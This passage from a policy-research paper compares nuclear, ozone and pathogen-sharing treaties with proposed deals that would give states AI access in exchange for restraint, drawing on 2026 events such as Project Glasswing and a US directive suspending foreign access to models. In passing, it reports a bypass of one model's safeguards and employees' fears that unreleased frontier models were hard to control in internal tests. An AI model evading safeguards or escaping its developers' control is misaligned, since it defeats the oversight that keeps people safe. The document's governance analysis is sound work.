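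Pfluger concludes that the money and technology were the dominant factor and that the threat of trade sanctions reinforced them. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because both were in place when China and India decided. Comparing industries within China is more informative. Refrigerator exporters had a reason to switch because they wanted to keep their foreign customers. Foam makers sold mostly within China and faced no such pressure, so their motivation came from the Fund's grants. This suggests that each tool reached companies the other would have missed.

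India was more reluctant and had less export trade to protect. In Pfluger's account, it joined because membership was the best way to get help and avoid sanctions, but it never dropped its objections about fairness. Payment did not resolve them, and they resurfaced when the money arrived more slowly than India had hoped. The complaint in India Environment Portal's *The phase continues* was that the country had expected about $2 billion from the Fund and had received just over $10 million.

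### What the money achieved

Every country has ratified the treaty. Developing countries froze their CFC use in 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and ended it in 2010, according to the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. MOPAN, a group of governments that assesses international organisations, reports projections that the ozone layer should return to its pre-1980 condition by mid-century if countries fully carry out the treaty.

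By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Payouts have averaged about $110 million a year since 1991, compared with about $25 million a year under the PIP Framework and far less under the Nagoya Protocol.

The Fund has also given most of its money to the countries whose restraint mattered most. It approved $3.71 billion for larger users of the chemicals and $350 million for countries that used very little. The WHO's rule of distributing pandemic vaccine by need does not reward cooperation in this way.

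Substitutes explain part of the success. DuPont and other manufacturers first protested that alternatives were too expensive, then developed them fairly quickly. Most people didn't know or care which coolant their refrigerator used. Some of the phase-out would probably have happened without the Fund once the substitutes were cheap, so the treaty's payments cannot account for its full effect.

The Fund still depends on donors refilling it every three years. After a record $965 million for 2024–2026, members met in Kigali in November 2026 to settle funding for the next period. By then they were also reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but strongly warm the climate. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, including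 $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, and the large unspent balance suggests that money was not the only constraint. But even in the best-known example of paying for restraint, the agreed sum covers only 41% to 57% of the estimated need.

Even so, the early results on HFCs are encouraging. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members met their first targets.

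### How the pathogen deals compare

Five features help to explain why these two treaties have done better than the pathogen deals.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Ozone | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | States able to build a bomb | Large producers and users | For access, often one provider; for benefits, most large manufacturers |
| Can others see compliance? | Fairly well at declared sites, poorly at hidden ones | Yes, from trade data and air measurements, though with gaps | Deliveries of vaccine are visible, but use of sequence data often is not |
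| Is there a substitute? | An ally's protection, for some states | Yes, other chemicals | Users can often find another sample; provider states cannot easily find another vaccine |
| Penalty for staying out | Limits on nuclear trade, with exceptions | A ban on trade in the chemicals | Almost none |
| Who pays? | Usually the buyer of the reactor | Governments of richer countries | Mostly companies, under contracts or voluntarily |

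Neither restraint treaty needed every state to join. A small country that kept using CFCs would have slowed the recovery of the ozone layer without preventing it. The NPT has survived with India, Pakistan and Israel outside it, although every additional nuclear power makes the world more dangerous. Both treaties could therefore start with the most important states and bring in others later.

Compliance was also easier to check than with sequence data, where an anonymous download from an open database may leave no evidence that the provider state can use. CFCs came from a limited number of factories and crossed borders in containers, and members have to report what they produce and trade each year. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air, which reveals some of what governments leave out of their reports. In 2026 they were still finding a gap between the reported and observed emissions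 of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. Such measurements cannot by themselves identify the offender, and in Kigali governments could not agree on how to set up more monitoring stations.

The PABS system may differ most from the ozone treaty in how it treats outsiders. A drug company that avoids PABS or a country that shares no viruses would lose nothing comparable to the trade in CFCs that states outside the ozone treaty stood to lose. The nuclear treaty falls in between. Exporters can refuse to sell, but Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, so someone has to make many sellers comply.

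The success of the nuclear and ozone treaties cannot establish that a pathogen treaty with a fund and a trade ban would work as well as the ozone treaty. Researchers know these two treaties well partly because they lasted, and each had several causes at once. With five features and so few treaties to compare, many explanations fit. In 1990 one major potential contributor to the Fund insisted that the programme should not become a precedent for other negotiations, and Pfluger doubts that its conditions will recur even for other environmental problems.

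The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a useful check on such a small sample. The convention also asks states to give something up, and its promise of scientific exchange for peaceful purposes closely resembles Article IV of the nuclear treaty, but it has no inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union joined and secretly built a large biological weapons programme, which was never detected through the treaty and which defectors eventually exposed. This suggests that a vague promise of technology does little by itself, although it cannot show that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme.

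Pathogen negotiators could change the penalty for staying out more easily than the other four features. Governments control access to their own markets, but nobody can make a virus unique to one country or make every download visible. Love's proposed condition on vaccine sales comes closest to the ozone treaty's trade ban. The ban was easier to enforce, though, because a country that refused CFCs from non-members could buy them from another member or switch to a substitute.

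## AI access in exchange for restraint: proposals and practice

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several deals in which a state would limit its AI development in return for AI, chips or trade. No government has signed one. But in 2026 many foreign governments and companies sought access to restricted American models, and their experience gives some idea of what suppliers ask for and how reliably they deliver.

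### Four proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which governments and companies would jointly buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. The paper compares the Collaborative with Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries, and with the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. Most of the proposal concerns development. More speculatively, the paper adds that the Collaborative could offer membership to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use.

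In the same year, Ho's co-author Robert Trager and others proposed a certification scheme enforced through trade. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. Ho and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in aviation, where states turn away flights from places without international certification. A complying country would mostly keep trade it already had, so the incentive is closer to the ozone treaty's trade ban than to a payment.

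Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) combined the two approaches. A coalition led by the United States would regulate AI at home, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits with members to make up for the burden of regulation. The coalition's control over the supply of advanced chips would give other countries another reason to join.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) moved beyond these first outlines and drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips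 (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries could keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because they come to fear superintelligence, and treat access to AI infrastructure as an extra incentive.

| Proposal | What a state gets | What it accepts | Who guarantees the deal | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
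| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Advanced AI on affordable terms | Stricter regulation or limits on military AI | The Collaborative, through contracts with developers | Loss of access, in principle |
| Certification scheme (2023) | Trade in AI products and inputs | AI rules that meet an international minimum | A certifying body, backed by members' trade laws | Import bans and export controls |
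| Chips for Peace (2024) | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Safety regulation and limits on the spread of dangerous AI | A coalition led by the United States | Loss of chips and benefits |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025) | Security, and infrastructure for permitted uses | No large training runs; monitored chips | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the forbidden project |

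How much a state gives up depends heavily on where the compute limit is set. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals to regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A country whose largest model took 10^23 operations to train would face international controls under the strictest limit but not under the loosest.

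The penalties in the last column mainly apply to a state that breaks its promise of restraint. The ozone treaty protects developing countries when the promised money falls short. As outlined, none of the four schemes gives similar protection to a recipient whose supplier stops delivering. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would at least check on each other.

Penalties also cannot undo the most serious breach, the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes such a release as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a supplier can restore access after cutting it off. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and a model that needed 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Even a state that keeps its promise for ten years may still have the weights at the end, and if it deletes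 them, it cannot easily prove that no copy survives.

### Sharing benefits or sharing power

A supplier can offer *benefit-sharing*, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, or *power-sharing*, which changes it. Hosted access is benefit-sharing because the supplier keeps control of the model. Handing over the weights is power-sharing, as is giving another state a vote on which models a company may train or release. The two can overlap, since a large enough irrevocable payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

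A state will want more for giving up a national AI programme than for tightening its laws. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may insist on a share of control, the concession a leading state will be most reluctant to make. That state would rather offer models a generation or more behind its best, or models built for a single field such as medicine, because neither threatens its lead.

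Either kind of sharing faces the commitment problem. Suppliers could reduce it by starting with small, reversible steps, by ratifying the deal as a treaty, or by placing assets with a third party that would hand them over after a breach. The recipient could pause its programme rather than dismantle it, so that it could restart if the supplier defaulted. But these safeguards work only while the supplier has something to lose by breaking its word. They could fail if one country's lead became so great that nobody could retaliate.

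*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most thorough account of what countries could share. It covers the resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, and money, such as part of AI companies' profits. In an access-for-restraint deal, chips and training methods would help the recipient build the model it had promised to withhold, and open weights would defeat a deal meant to prevent their release. Money has neither drawback, but does little for a government that wants its own AI.

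Dennis and colleagues also identify five difficulties with benefit-sharing. It may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, and the parties' interests may conflict too much for them to agree. Sharing can also increase the danger by giving more actors access to powerful systems or by speeding up a race. Leading states may be unwilling to share for strategic reasons, and they may use access to coerce countries that depend on it.

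The risk of coercion grows as a deal succeeds, because once a country's hospitals and ministries rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to withdraw it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk help, such as funding digital infrastructure, while governments discuss larger bargains. Such help seems sensible for development, but it would give a state with an advanced model little reason to keep the model private.

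### Who got access in 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use it for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

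Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the access was clearly useful. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries friendly to the United States, which includes France, Germany, India and Japan but no country in Africa or Latin America.

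Ten days after that expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, in any country, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. Nothing in this account suggests that foreign governments had done anything wrong, and a country that had kept every promise under a restraint deal would also have lost access to these models.

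| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 2 June | It announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| Early June | It offers access to the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| 12 June | The United States bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | It lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
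| 30 June | It lifts the order, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |
| September | ENISA starts testing Mythos 5; the White House asks companies to hold new models back from British testers |
| October | The United States drops that request |

The European Union lost its promised access within days of the offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that talks with Anthropic had centred on how ENISA would keep the model secure. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that it did not get the newer version 5.1.

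The access was worth less by the time ENISA received it. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after it announced Mythos. ENISA's five-month wait took up 36% to 63% of that period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sooner than Anthropic had forecast, said it had overtaken Anthropic's models, and gave it to ENISA within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

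Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, had a similar experience. In September, Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the White House had changed its position by 11 October.

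These interruptions were short. Fable 5 was back after 19 days. Many users could manage without it for that long, but an agency under cyberattack might not, and nobody could have known on 12 June how long the interruption would last.

A contract with the developer would not have prevented it. In June, G7 leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban on foreigners, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government was choosing which organisations could use the latest models, although a White House official denied that it approves private releases. By September, a "trusted partner" programme was giving companies early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns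 Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found little clarity about it outside the administration. Any assurance of access to American models would have to come from the US government as well as the company.

### What recipients gave in return

None of these governments or companies publicly accepted a limit on its own AI development or release in return for access. They instead provided money, security measures and information. British testers, for example, helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before its launch.

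Private contracts may contain unpublished terms, but some recipients' later actions make a ban on releasing open weights unlikely. Amazon's cloud division was one of Glasswing's launch partners, and on 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. French organisations joined Glasswing in June, and in October the Paris company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). France had not promised to stop Mistral, and there is no sign that anyone asked it to.

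The closest thing to exchanging AI access for restraint is in ordinary terms of service. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but customers remain free to build them in any other way.

The US government has used access as an incentive before, also without asking for restraint of this kind. In January 2025, the White House (2025) announced an AI chip scheme under which a company based in a close ally could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in countries around the world if it met high security standards. The scheme was meant to keep "frontier training at home", so it limited other countries' AI by controlling where the chips went, without needing promises from their governments. The announcement described the companies' status as "enduring", but the scheme is now defunct, according to *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025),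 an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Its successor, the American AI Exports Program, offers allies complete packages of AI technology but seeks something different in return. Mintz (2025), a law firm, describes the aim as getting partners to adopt American systems over those of adversaries. A country can satisfy that by buying American systems, even if it keeps developing its own models.

The lack of restraint deals in 2026 is weak evidence that such deals cannot work, because most recipients of access were banks, utilities, software companies and public agencies with no frontier model to withhold. China, whose companies publish the strongest open weights, was not among the countries on the Glasswing list. The year's events are better evidence of whether a supplier can keep access open than of whether offering access could secure restraint.

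### What the offer is worth

Assured access is worth only as much as it adds to what a state could get without the deal. Anyone has been able to pay for Fable 5 since July, so a guarantee would add protection against a future cut-off and perhaps a lower price. It would add more for models that the public cannot buy. The restrictions of 2026 therefore gave the United States something to bargain with, but also made its promises less believable.

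A state can also download an open-weight model. In late 2026 the best of these are Chinese and trail the best hosted models by some months. Amazon's figures for Ergo give a rough idea of what a gap can mean. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

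If Opus costs $1 per attempt and Ergo 10 cents, each success costs about $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. A ministry would do best to try Ergo first and pay for Opus only when Ergo fails. On these figures, Opus would succeed where Ergo failed on at least 20 tasks in every 100. Those could be the most important tasks, such as finding a flaw before an attacker does, but the ministry would hardly need the deal for routine work. The comparison covers only coding, and neither model is the best of its kind.

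The deal would affect this gap. If every developer that publishes weights agreed to stop, open models would fall further behind and hosted access would become more valuable. But a single large developer that stayed out would give everybody a free alternative, including states that had already signed.

In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that two suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the more powerful models have been hard to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

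If the companies did that, the models on sale could improve slowly while open ones caught up. A state that had traded restraint for hosted access would see its benefit shrink even as the supplier's real lead grew. The contract could instead promise access to whatever the supplier uses internally, after a fixed delay. But the supplier would then have to share systems that its staff consider unsafe, and governments worried about open weights are unlikely to want that.

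### How access can transfer capability

Hosted access keeps the weights with the provider, but it can still help a recipient build a stronger model of its own through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The recipient sends the hosted model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

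On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is indeed common, and not illegal in itself, but it can still break a supplier's terms.

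How much the Chinese companies gained is less clear. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, selling access has already considerably weakened the offer behind an access-for-restraint deal.

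A guaranteed customer would have an even better opportunity to distill the model. If a state's ministries and universities sent a hosted model a million requests a day, and the national laboratory kept 1% of the answers for training, the laboratory would collect 3.65 million examples a year. The supplier would struggle to tell the requests behind them from ordinary use. Distillation could also preserve the recipient's threat to publish, because the laboratory could update the withheld model using the access it received for withholding it.

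Civil nuclear assistance created a similar problem, but an AI supplier has more control because it can see every request, limit how many a customer makes and cut off a customer it suspects. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies may restrict access to prevent imitation, and warned that a widely used model may be difficult to protect. Tighter limits would also make access less useful, especially for researchers who want to study a model closely or adapt it to a local language.

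### Use, ownership or a say

European leaders have mostly asked to use American models. At the G7 summit in June, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted Europe's citizens and companies to be able to "safely use the best AI models" (The National, 2026). She argued that sharing technology served both sides' interests because each already used the other's. French president Emmanuel Macron also pressed Donald Trump on access, according to Newsday.

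The June order gave Europeans a reason to want AI of their own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that members of a European Parliament committee questioned Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers when Anthropic appeared before them in July. Some companies had started looking for alternatives before the order. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral while European institutions were still waiting for Mythos.

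The African Union puts more weight on ownership. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) summarises the Union's non-binding 2024 strategy as a plan to build up the continent's infrastructure, expertise and research and to develop African solutions. Hosted access would serve only part of that plan. In Africa, 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, so most could not use a hosted model directly, though they might benefit if a clinic or a ministry did.

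Other demands are for a say in how companies develop and release AI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was preparing in October to call for international regulation. The European Union has gone further by giving its regulators legal powers, enforceable since August, to examine the most powerful general-purpose models. A regulator that can demand access has less reason to trade anything for it, but European law cannot make the US government allow an American company to comply.

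Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that poorer countries want control over AI, but that benefit-sharing is more likely to deepen their dependence. They cite the disappointing returns from genetic resources as a warning. In their view, India could use its large market to demand access to frontier models and the means to build them.

Under an access-for-restraint deal, India would get to use foreign models in return for limiting its own. A supplier could make the deal more attractive by adding a say over safety tests or release decisions, which would be a form of power-sharing. Most countries could not make such a deal because they have no frontier model to limit. They would have to offer access to their markets instead, or join a scheme like Trager's that rewards countries for regulating AI.

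## How far the pathogen record carries over to AI

Few people have compared pathogen deals directly with AI deals, and nobody seems to have done so at length. Belfield comes closest, in a footnote that describes the Nagoya Protocol as giving poorer countries benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. The footnote likens those resources to the shared data that companies use to train AI models, and leaves poorer countries' bargaining power to further research. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review, lists the Protocol's online register of permits among promising examples that nobody had yet applied to AI. Bot Populi's *Large Looting Models* condemns the collection of training data by comparing it to *biopiracy*, the taking of genetic resources without consent or payment.

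Belfield and Bot Populi mainly discuss what poorer countries already supply to AI companies, not rewarding states for restraint. The pathogen record is a good guide to a deal that gives states access in return for restraint only if the two exchanges have the same form, face the same obstacles and involve similar parties.

### Paying for an act and paying for restraint

A country that promises to keep an AI model private has to go on keeping that promise, whereas a country that sends a virus sample has done its part once the sample arrives. The AI deal therefore needs a rule about when the restraint ends.

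Older treaties offer little help with this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. For an agreement that caps the computing power used in training, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for raising the cap.

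A promise not to publish needs a different rule. Suppose a national laboratory keeps a model private, and a year later a foreign company publishes one that is just as capable. Withholding the first model would no longer protect anyone, and the state could reasonably ask to be released from its promise. If nobody publishes an equivalent, the state has to keep its model private until defences improve, perhaps for the whole ten years of the deal. Each participant therefore has to hold back for longer when restraint works well worldwide, and may want to be paid more for it.

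A state would also want to know how quickly it could leave an AI agreement. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre build so far, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. The Pandemic Agreement binds members for at least three years. Few governments would accept that for AI, because their view of the risks could change several times in that time.

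The positions on open access are also reversed in AI. In the PABS talks, poorer countries generally want to control who uses their sequences, while richer ones defend open databases. According to diplomatic sources cited by Third World Network, the European Union, Norway, Japan and Switzerland have opposed registering users or making them accept data access agreements, saying this is technically difficult. With AI, the leading developers want to control who uses their best models, and countries without such models have the most to gain from open weights.

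*Open access or open extraction*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, accuses developed countries of inconsistency because they already require similar agreements to protect their own genomic data. The accusation seems fair, but the behaviour is easy to explain, since governments tend to favour control over what they own and open access to what they need. A government that defends open sequence databases in Geneva may see no contradiction in asking another state to keep its model weights private, though the other state probably will.

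This reversal matters most for people outside the deal. A successful pathogen deal gets the virus to scientists and vaccine to poorer countries, but a successful AI deal keeps private a model that anyone could have downloaded. The state that signed gets hosted access in return, while a university in a third country that would have used the open model gets nothing. The deal will be hard to defend to other countries unless publishing the model is clearly dangerous or the supplier offers them access too.

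The safety argument for controlling access to pathogen data is much the same as the one made by people who worry about open AI weights. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* reports on a letter warning that the draft PABS system would allow anonymous access to genetic databases without requiring anyone to track how people use the data. The letter also warned that AI tools may make it easier to design harmful pathogens. In the pathogen talks, this safety argument favours the poorer countries' position. Governments that want restraint on open weights could therefore gain some goodwill by agreeing to register users of the most dangerous sequences.

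### Which obstacles apply to hosted AI

Pathogen negotiators have struggled to bind private companies, secure delivery when products are scarce, and trace who uses a genetic sequence. A supplier of hosted AI would face all three problems in a different form.

In February 2026, Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 5* set out two ways for the pathogen negotiators to bind companies. The WHO could sign contracts with them, which would require every user to register. Or governments could enforce the rules themselves, as they do under the treaty on marine life in the high seas. The South Centre objects to any annex that obliges states to share pathogens but lets companies choose whether to take part.

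AI suppliers are easier to bind because there are few of them and their governments know where they are. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can make a company comply. The worry for a recipient is that the supplier's government will use this power to stop delivery.

Binding companies is harder for the recipient state, which has to keep its own developers from publishing. It can instruct a national laboratory not to publish, but it would have to pay a private company or pass a law. A state that cannot control its companies cannot guarantee the restraint it offers in the deal.

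Scarcity also works differently for AI. A factory has to make every dose of vaccine, while a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost. But each answer from the model uses computing power, which can run short. Suppose a developer's servers can handle 100 million requests an hour, and it has promised 10% of that capacity to foreign governments. During a major cyberattack, domestic customers send 120 million requests an hour. The developer has to turn away 30 million of those requests if it keeps its promise, or 20 million if it breaks it. Its own government may well tell it to break the promise, as governments did with vaccines.

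The shortage should at least be easier to manage, because the same servers can be used again an hour later and a developer can give less urgent customers a smaller model. The PIP Framework's use of a percentage of real-time production would also carry over well. A fixed number of requests could become worthless if later models need far more computing power for each task, but a share of the supplier's computing capacity would grow with the supplier.

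A supplier can withdraw hosted access to an AI model, but it can't take back vaccine doses already given. If a country receives 10 million doses in March and the supplier's government bans exports in April, the people already vaccinated are still protected, whereas a country that relies on a hosted model loses all access at once if the supplier cuts it off. Dependence is therefore a bigger problem for AI than scarcity is.

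Belfield describes a possible compromise in which a joint AI project would transfer its model weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which would then offer access in that country, much as a central plant enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous uses. A recipient with its own licensed copy could keep using the model during an export ban, but the supplier would accept a risk of theft that hosted access avoids.

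Tracing users is what changes most between pathogens and AI. PABS negotiators still disagree about whether to identify users at all. *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026) reports that some want identity checks while others see them as a barrier to research, and that it is still open whether some types of user could face lighter requirements. Third World Network reports that by July countries were open to making users click to accept terms before they get a sequence, but had not agreed on whether those terms should include benefit-sharing. This dispute would hardly arise with hosted AI, because customers normally have accounts and the developer can log every request.

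The recipient would find it much harder to check what the supplier provides with AI than with vaccines. A drug regulator can test a batch of vaccine before anyone uses it, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight. It could move a foreign ministry to a weaker version when its servers were busy, and the ministry might not notice for weeks. A good contract would let the recipient run its own tests regularly and compare the results with what the supplier's best customers get.

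The supplier also cannot tell from logs of hosted use whether the recipient is keeping its side of the bargain, and it can infer little about the next model from a promise about one. Pathogen databases have a similar difficulty, because terms can differ between sequences on the same platform. Health Policy Watch reports that researchers using Pathoplexus restricted the use of Bundibugyo sequences but made a hantavirus sequence fully open. AI developers also decide terms model by model, so a deal has to cover models that do not exist yet.

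### Who would have to agree

Almost every state takes part in the WHO talks, because the next dangerous virus could appear anywhere. This uncertainty helps the negotiators a little, since a government that does not know whether it will supply the next virus or only need the vaccine has some reason to want rules that are fair to both. Governments face no such uncertainty with frontier AI. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, so they have a good idea which countries can do it, and a poor country will not become one of them by chance.

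Restraint on AI therefore requires agreement from far fewer parties than pathogen sharing does, but each party matters more because a single release can defeat the deal. An agreement among the few states that host capable developers could cover most of the danger for a time, whereas a PABS system with the same few members would achieve very little.

More parties have something to trade than can release a frontier model. Belfield points out that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that American allies could in principle withhold such resources from a project that excluded them. Belfield doubts they would, since they would much rather join and the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. Still, they have more leverage than they would from their own AI models alone.

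The number of capable states may also grow. Finke imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the largest training run the agreement allows. A deal that includes every capable state at the start might be missing one or two a few years later.

Countries with neither models nor chips are in a weaker position than Indonesia was in 2006. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many of them will join an AI regime only if they receive benefits, but with no model to withhold, they would need another source of leverage. In the footnote on the Nagoya Protocol, Belfield suggests that misuse of AI in poorer countries might threaten richer ones, much as biosafety failures there do. That gives richer countries a good reason to pay for regulation and safeguards, but not for a model that a poorer country could never have built.

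The pathogen comparison fits better when a proposal aims to include nearly every state. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a framework with annexes for governments to negotiate and would link governance to fair access. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a *framework convention*, a treaty that begins with general duties and leaves much of the detail to later agreements called protocols. Both designs look much like the Pandemic Agreement.

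### What the pathogen record predicts

The clearest prediction from the pathogen record is that AI would change several times before a near-universal treaty of this kind was ready. The pandemic talks began with unusual political attention. The special session that launched them in December 2021 was only the second in the WHO's history, according to The Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Even if governments meet the May 2027 deadline, the talks will have taken five years and five months, and the treaty will still need sixty ratifications.

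Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap between hosted and open models should be roughly similar, because the best open models are Chinese. The pandemic talks will have lasted at least nine times as long as that gap. If AI talks took that long, open models would catch up with the model that prompted them more than four years before governments could sign anything, even if open models trailed by a full year.

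| Negotiation | Main parties | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's health agreement with the United States | 2 states | Under 3 months from the American strategy to signature |
| Montreal Protocol | Many states | Under 3 years from the signing of its parent treaty |
| PIP Framework | WHO members | About 3.5 years from the first intergovernmental meeting to adoption |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two superpowers, then many states | Under 5 years from first drafts to entry into force |
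| Pandemic Agreement and annex | WHO members | At least 5 years and 5 months until states can sign |
| START, on cutting nuclear arsenals | 2 states | 9 years of intermittent talks |

An AI deal could be quicker because fewer states would have to agree, but the table only weakly supports this. Scher and colleagues note that START took the United States and the Soviet Union nine years, while the ozone negotiations took less than three with many more countries. How much the main parties want an agreement seems to matter at least as much as how many there are. A slow treaty could also remain useful if it covered a category, such as any model within a year of the frontier, rather than only the models that existed when it was negotiated. The Pandemic Agreement similarly covers viruses that nobody has discovered yet.

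Negotiators would probably also leave the hardest guarantees until later. After the September 2024 round of pandemic talks, Think Global Health's *The Pandemic Agreement Fractures in the Latest Negotiations* reported that countries might adopt the treaty first and take up the issues dividing them afterward. That is roughly what happened with the pathogen annex. Villalobos and Maas describe longer delays, with the Nagoya Protocol coming into force 21 years after the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change 11 years after its parent treaty. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are already in a stalemate, so the details are bound to be difficult.

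Villalobos and Maas propose writing precise duties into the main AI treaty wherever states already agree, and listing the protocols that must follow, perhaps with deadlines. The first idea seems better than the second, because governments missed the deadline for the PABS annex even though the unfinished annex was holding up the whole treaty.

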